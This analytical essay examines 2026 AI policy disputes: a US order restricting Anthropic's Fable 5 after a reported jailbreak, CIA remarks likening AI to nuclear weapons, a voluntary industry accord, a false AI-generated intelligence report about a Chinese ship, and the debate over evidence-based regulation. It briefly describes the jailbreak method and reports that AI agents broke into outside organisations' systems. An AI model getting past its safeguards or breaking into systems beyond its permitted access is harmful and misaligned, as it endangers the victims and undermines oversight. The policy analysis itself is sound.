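The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get a model past its safeguards. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, also mentions reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards.

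The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability and that defenders used it every day. The government had described its evidence to the company only verbally.

Anthropic's argument was about uplift. Withdrawing Fable 5 protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from another company's model. AISI's tests that spring give this some support, since GPT-5.5 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the same simulated attack about equally often. But those tests covered an older Mythos model. More than 100 experts and company leaders made much the same point when they told the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at hacking.

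The government never published its case, but a reasonable one exists. Anthropic suspected that no company could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and thought somebody would probably find a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, such a jailbreak could give the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few customers. A bypass demonstrated only on minor flaws may be able to do more, and officials who waited for a serious break-in would have acted too late.

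The order suited this case poorly, though, because it left Americans free to use the model, and a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. The department's legal powers partly explain the choice, since export controls cover what reaches foreigners and treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export.

Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. But it complained that if the government applied the June standard to everyone, no company could release a new frontier model, because testers can find narrow jailbreaks in all of them.

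The order affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI agreed for the first time to let the government vet a new model's users client by client, according to *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Critics called the result a de facto licensing scheme. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the launch.

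The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the weakness that Amazon researchers had identified. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his officials had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). According to Baran (2026), the department justified the change with an updated evaluation of diversion risk, the chance that a product will reach somebody who shouldn't have it. It reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) still describes the controls in its headline as ones the department "never explained".

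The new safeguards suggest that officials thought Anthropic had reduced the threat, though they may also have decided they had overestimated it at first. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, which a developer preparing its next model would want to know. They also can't tell whether the NSA's test of a Mythos model influenced the decision to impose the order. Senator Warner had described the test publicly the day before the order.

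### Ratcliffe's "digital nuclear weapons"

On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that he had discussed frontier models with the president's advisers. He said it "would not be misplaced" to call the models' capabilities akin to digital nuclear weapons. The quotation is from the CIA's published text of his prepared remarks, Ratcliffe (2026), *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*.

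Ratcliffe cited no test, incident or intelligence assessment for the comparison. The closest his speech came to evidence was an estimate that a Russian recruit who reaches the battlefield in Ukraine survives for 20 to 35 minutes, largely because of drones. He took the figure from open-source reporting, and it is weak evidence about frontier models, since cheap drones were killing soldiers before any of the models in dispute existed.

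One news report made Ratcliffe's claim about AI stronger than it was in his prepared text. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he had likened AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons" that are "rewriting the reality of conflict". In the prepared text, the second phrase comes much earlier and describes AI, quantum computing and biotechnology together. He may have phrased it differently on stage, but a reader of the article would think he had attributed the whole change to AI.

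The comparison with nuclear weapons has some basis, since rival states are competing for AI and people could use it to do great harm far away. But it is misleading in ways that matter for policy. Software updates can limit the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack but not from a nuclear explosion. Hospitals can also rent AI models to find weaknesses in their own systems, a protective use that warheads don't have. Anyone who has a model's files can copy them, whereas a second bomb requires more uranium or plutonium. The administration probably didn't take the comparison literally, since it allowed Fable 5 back on sale that same day.

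AFP read the remark as a tacit defence of the June restrictions. But Ratcliffe spent most of the speech arguing that the CIA should adopt technology faster. He said the agency used to need up to 24 months to buy a new technology and at least nine more to check its security, and now aimed to complete most purchases within six months. He said it could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach". The same frightening projection can therefore support both keeping a technology from others and adopting it quickly oneself. Ratcliffe also admitted that he could not predict how fast AI would advance.

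Officials who warn of a race could make the warning testable by estimating the lead. AISI found in 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models performed on cyber tasks much like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If a new American rule delayed releases by two months for testing, the delay would use up about 29 to 50 per cent of that lead. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the testing justified that loss, but they would be arguing about something measurable. The estimate would still be uncertain, because Chinese companies may have better models that they haven't released. American politicians argued about the "missile gap" of 1960 without any such measurement, and the gap turned out to favour the United States.

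### Deciding against limits

Governments have also chosen not to act because they lacked proof and feared losing a race. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to rules not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

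After vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The demand for evidence delayed legislation by about a year and led to a weaker law. But the new law collects evidence, which critics of the first bill could fairly claim as a success. Nobody can tell whether the vetoed bill would have prevented any harm in the meantime.

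In Washington the argument has more often been about rivals. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance told other governments that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". President Trump took a similar line in September 2026, after weeks of news about AI agents that had broken into outside systems. Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that he had rejected other guardrails. According to CBS News and the Associated Press, he said on 26 September that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

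These remarks, as quoted, are about who should decide and how fast the country should go, and they include no estimate of how likely any harm is. A defender of Trump could say that a president doesn't need such an estimate to believe that American limits would bind only Americans. Trump also did not ignore the danger entirely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026) describes an arrangement that could reduce the risk of an accident without slowing either country's companies.

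On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, 2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

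The six include all four companies whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems that year. An external auditor could be useful to them and to the public, especially if its findings are published. But the accord gives the government no power to make a company act on findings it dislikes.

In June the government imposed a binding order on one company after a reported jailbreak that led to no known harm. In September, after break-ins at hundreds of organisations, it accepted voluntary promises from six companies. Going by the public record, it acted more forcefully when it had less evidence. Officials may have had secret reasons in June. They also had a legal tool ready for keeping technology from foreigners, but no equivalent for agents that American companies had built and failed to control. The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic.

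The White House's Super Intelligence Force is due to report in early February 2027, which will be the next chance to see whether the administration links its policy to a published assessment.

### A Chinese ship and a false report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four sources who said the military had moved to intercept the ship.

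Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine information about a ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had been used to produce it, and called off the operation.

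One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and neither did the command in Hawaii that had supplied the cargo information.

Ten days later Biddle (2026) argued in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, an article for the American news site the Intercept, that the incident deserved more attention than rogue AI. He described that month's alarm about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger had put the odds of extinction above 10 per cent. Members of Congress were proposing an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a halt to development. Biddle complained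 that nobody had explained how a language model would end humanity, whereas this incident could have led to extinction.

Biddle was relaying CNN's reporting, so his article is not a second source for the facts. Other outlets repeated the story with small changes. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources instead of two. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) dates the near-war to September, when CNN published the story, rather than to the spring. It summarises a Guardian article by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, and cautions that the episode was "as-yet independently unverified".

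If the four sources are right, an AI error reached officers through ordinary channels and they acted on it until somebody checked. That doesn't establish that a boarding would have caused a war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the boarding had an 80 per cent chance of going ahead if nobody had checked, that a boarding had a 10 per cent chance of leading to an exchange of fire, that the shooting had a 10 per cent chance of growing into a war, and that the war had a 5 per cent chance of becoming nuclear. The chance of a nuclear war would then be 1 in 2,500. Even a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, according to RAND's study of the subject, but a 1 in 2,500 chance would still be forty times the floor for Britain's national risk assessment.

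Biddle's objection to the rogue AI scenarios also applies to his own, because people have seen only the first steps of either. Rogue agents have broken into companies but have not shut down a country. Aircraft have launched because of a false report, but no war followed.

His argument about which dangers get attention is stronger, though the evidence is mixed. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that AI and nuclear risk has come up at the UN, in Congress and at several US–China summits. The worry in those discussions is often that AI will enter decisions about nuclear weapons. The ship report involved a much more mundane problem, a mistake about a cargo in an analyst's office, which a policy on launch decisions would not have caught.

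Most of the charts described earlier would also have missed it. Intelligence officers used a tool they trusted, and the threat came from their own side. There was no attacker, so the incident has no row in a grid of attacker types. Warnings about autonomous machines don't cover it because the AI did not escape anyone's control. ODNI's March 2026 assessment lists help for analysts among the uses of AI, but its main safety advice for those uses concerns autonomy, which was not the problem here.

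The second use of AI, putting the chatbot's conclusion into the standard format, may have done as much damage as the first because it hid where the conclusion had come from. The Iraq estimate similarly lost the doubts in the earlier papers it built on. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources. A line such as "a chatbot identified this cargo, and nobody has confirmed it" might have stopped the operation before any aircraft took off. Officials familiar with the government's AI systems told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI-produced information.

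### How much proof before a rule?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report summarises research and leaves the choice to governments.

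In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. A laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026 found no significant advantage for novices with AI, but its range of plausible effects included a substantial one. The danger may have been small, but the companies could not have known that in advance, and the trial does not settle it.

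Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora, Jennifer Chayes and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025) that scientific understanding, rather than hype, should inform AI rules. The strongest reason to agree is that a mistaken rule can also do harm. It can stop hospitals from using a model that finds flaws in their software, or burden small companies with paperwork that large ones can afford, while doing nothing about the real danger. The June order, which disabled a model for every customer over what Anthropic calls a narrow jailbreak, is a good example.

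They also think governments should help produce evidence faster rather than just wait for proof. They suggest that governments encourage tests before release, require companies to be more open, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply to the wider movement for evidence-based rules. They agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but warn that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Harms that are easy to count get more study than diffuse ones, and there is no record of harms that have never happened.

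Casper and his co-authors also point to tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which called for more research to put off regulation long after scientists had good reason for concern. They conclude that the first AI rules should make it easier to find and study risks, and they list 15 such goals. The comparison has a limit, because by the mid-1960s doctors had large studies of deaths among smokers, and nobody has an equivalent for most AI dangers. Their point about delay still holds, because they want governments to fix this lack of studies.

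The two groups therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, and both would probably welcome a duty to report incidents. They disagree about what to do when a serious harm is plausible and good evidence may be years away. The answer depends partly on how likely the harm is. In an invented example, a rule costs £30 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of an AI accident that costs £10 billion. Half the experts put that chance at 0.1 per cent and the other half at 2 per cent. If the first half are right, the rule loses £25 million a year on average, and if the second half are right, it gains £70 million. A one-year study would show which half is right.

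| Situation | Expected gain over ten years if the government acts now | If it waits for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repeal the rule, and the study happens either way | £225 million | £315 million |
| The government can repeal the rule, and the study happens either way | £337.5 million | £315 million |
| The government can repeal the rule, and companies release the data only if the rule makes them | £337.5 million | Nothing |

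Waiting is the better choice only in the first row, where a bad rule would be permanent. Some people worry about this case because they expect regulators to keep rules long after they have stopped making sense. In the third row, a government that waits for evidence before acting never gets any, which is the problem Casper and his co-authors describe.

American experience since 2023 suggests that some rules are easy to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI when he took office, and the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. But both were executive measures, and a law passed by Congress would be harder to undo. Companies also cannot recover the costs they bore during those 18 days.

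It is less clear whether companies and agencies will provide evidence without being required to. Anthropic published its espionage report voluntarily, and companies have let AISI test their models. But Anthropic left out the victims' names and the technical traces that would have let others check its account, and the public learned of the Chinese ship only because officials spoke to reporters anonymously. The agencies that assessed AI risks to infrastructure in 2024 left out how likely those risks were, partly because nobody had required them to include it. These cases support Casper's side on mandatory reporting, but they don't show that governments should ban or license models on the same thin evidence.

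### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

Each party to these disputes has something to gain. AFP reported that AWS announced $1 billion in credits for US intelligence agencies at the conference where Ratcliffe compared AI to nuclear weapons. The CIA wants faster purchasing and AWS wants to sell to it, so a frightening comparison helps both. That doesn't make the comparison false, but Ratcliffe gave no evidence for it, which is a better reason to discount it.

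A reader who discounts a claim because of its author's interests can also reach a wrong answer. A sceptic who ignored the Air Force's missile gap estimates and trusted the Army's and Navy's would still have been wrong by a factor of more than ten.

Anthropic's interests conflicted in June. Its business depends partly on persuading customers that its models are unusually capable, but after the order it needed to persuade the government that one bypass had added nothing unusual. Both claims can be true, since a model may be the best overall and still be no better than its rivals at finding a few known flaws. Anthropic's admission that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak deserves particular weight because it made the company's case harder to argue.

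Some critics suspect that employees who warn of extinction are advertising their companies' power. Coxon anticipated this and wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. NDTV reported that he had left before his shares vested, so resigning probably cost him money. That is decent evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be mistaken.

The critics have interests as well. The ship story suited Biddle's argument, and it suited Gebru and Bender's argument that policymakers worry too much about superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in dangerous settings. CNN's sources may have wanted to slow Hegseth's drive to spread AI through the military. One of them complained that there was "no real guidance" on how human supervision of AI in targeting would prevent civilian deaths. Readers cannot judge the sources' motives without knowing who they are, but the Pentagon could,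 without naming them, say whether the aircraft took off and who found the mistake.
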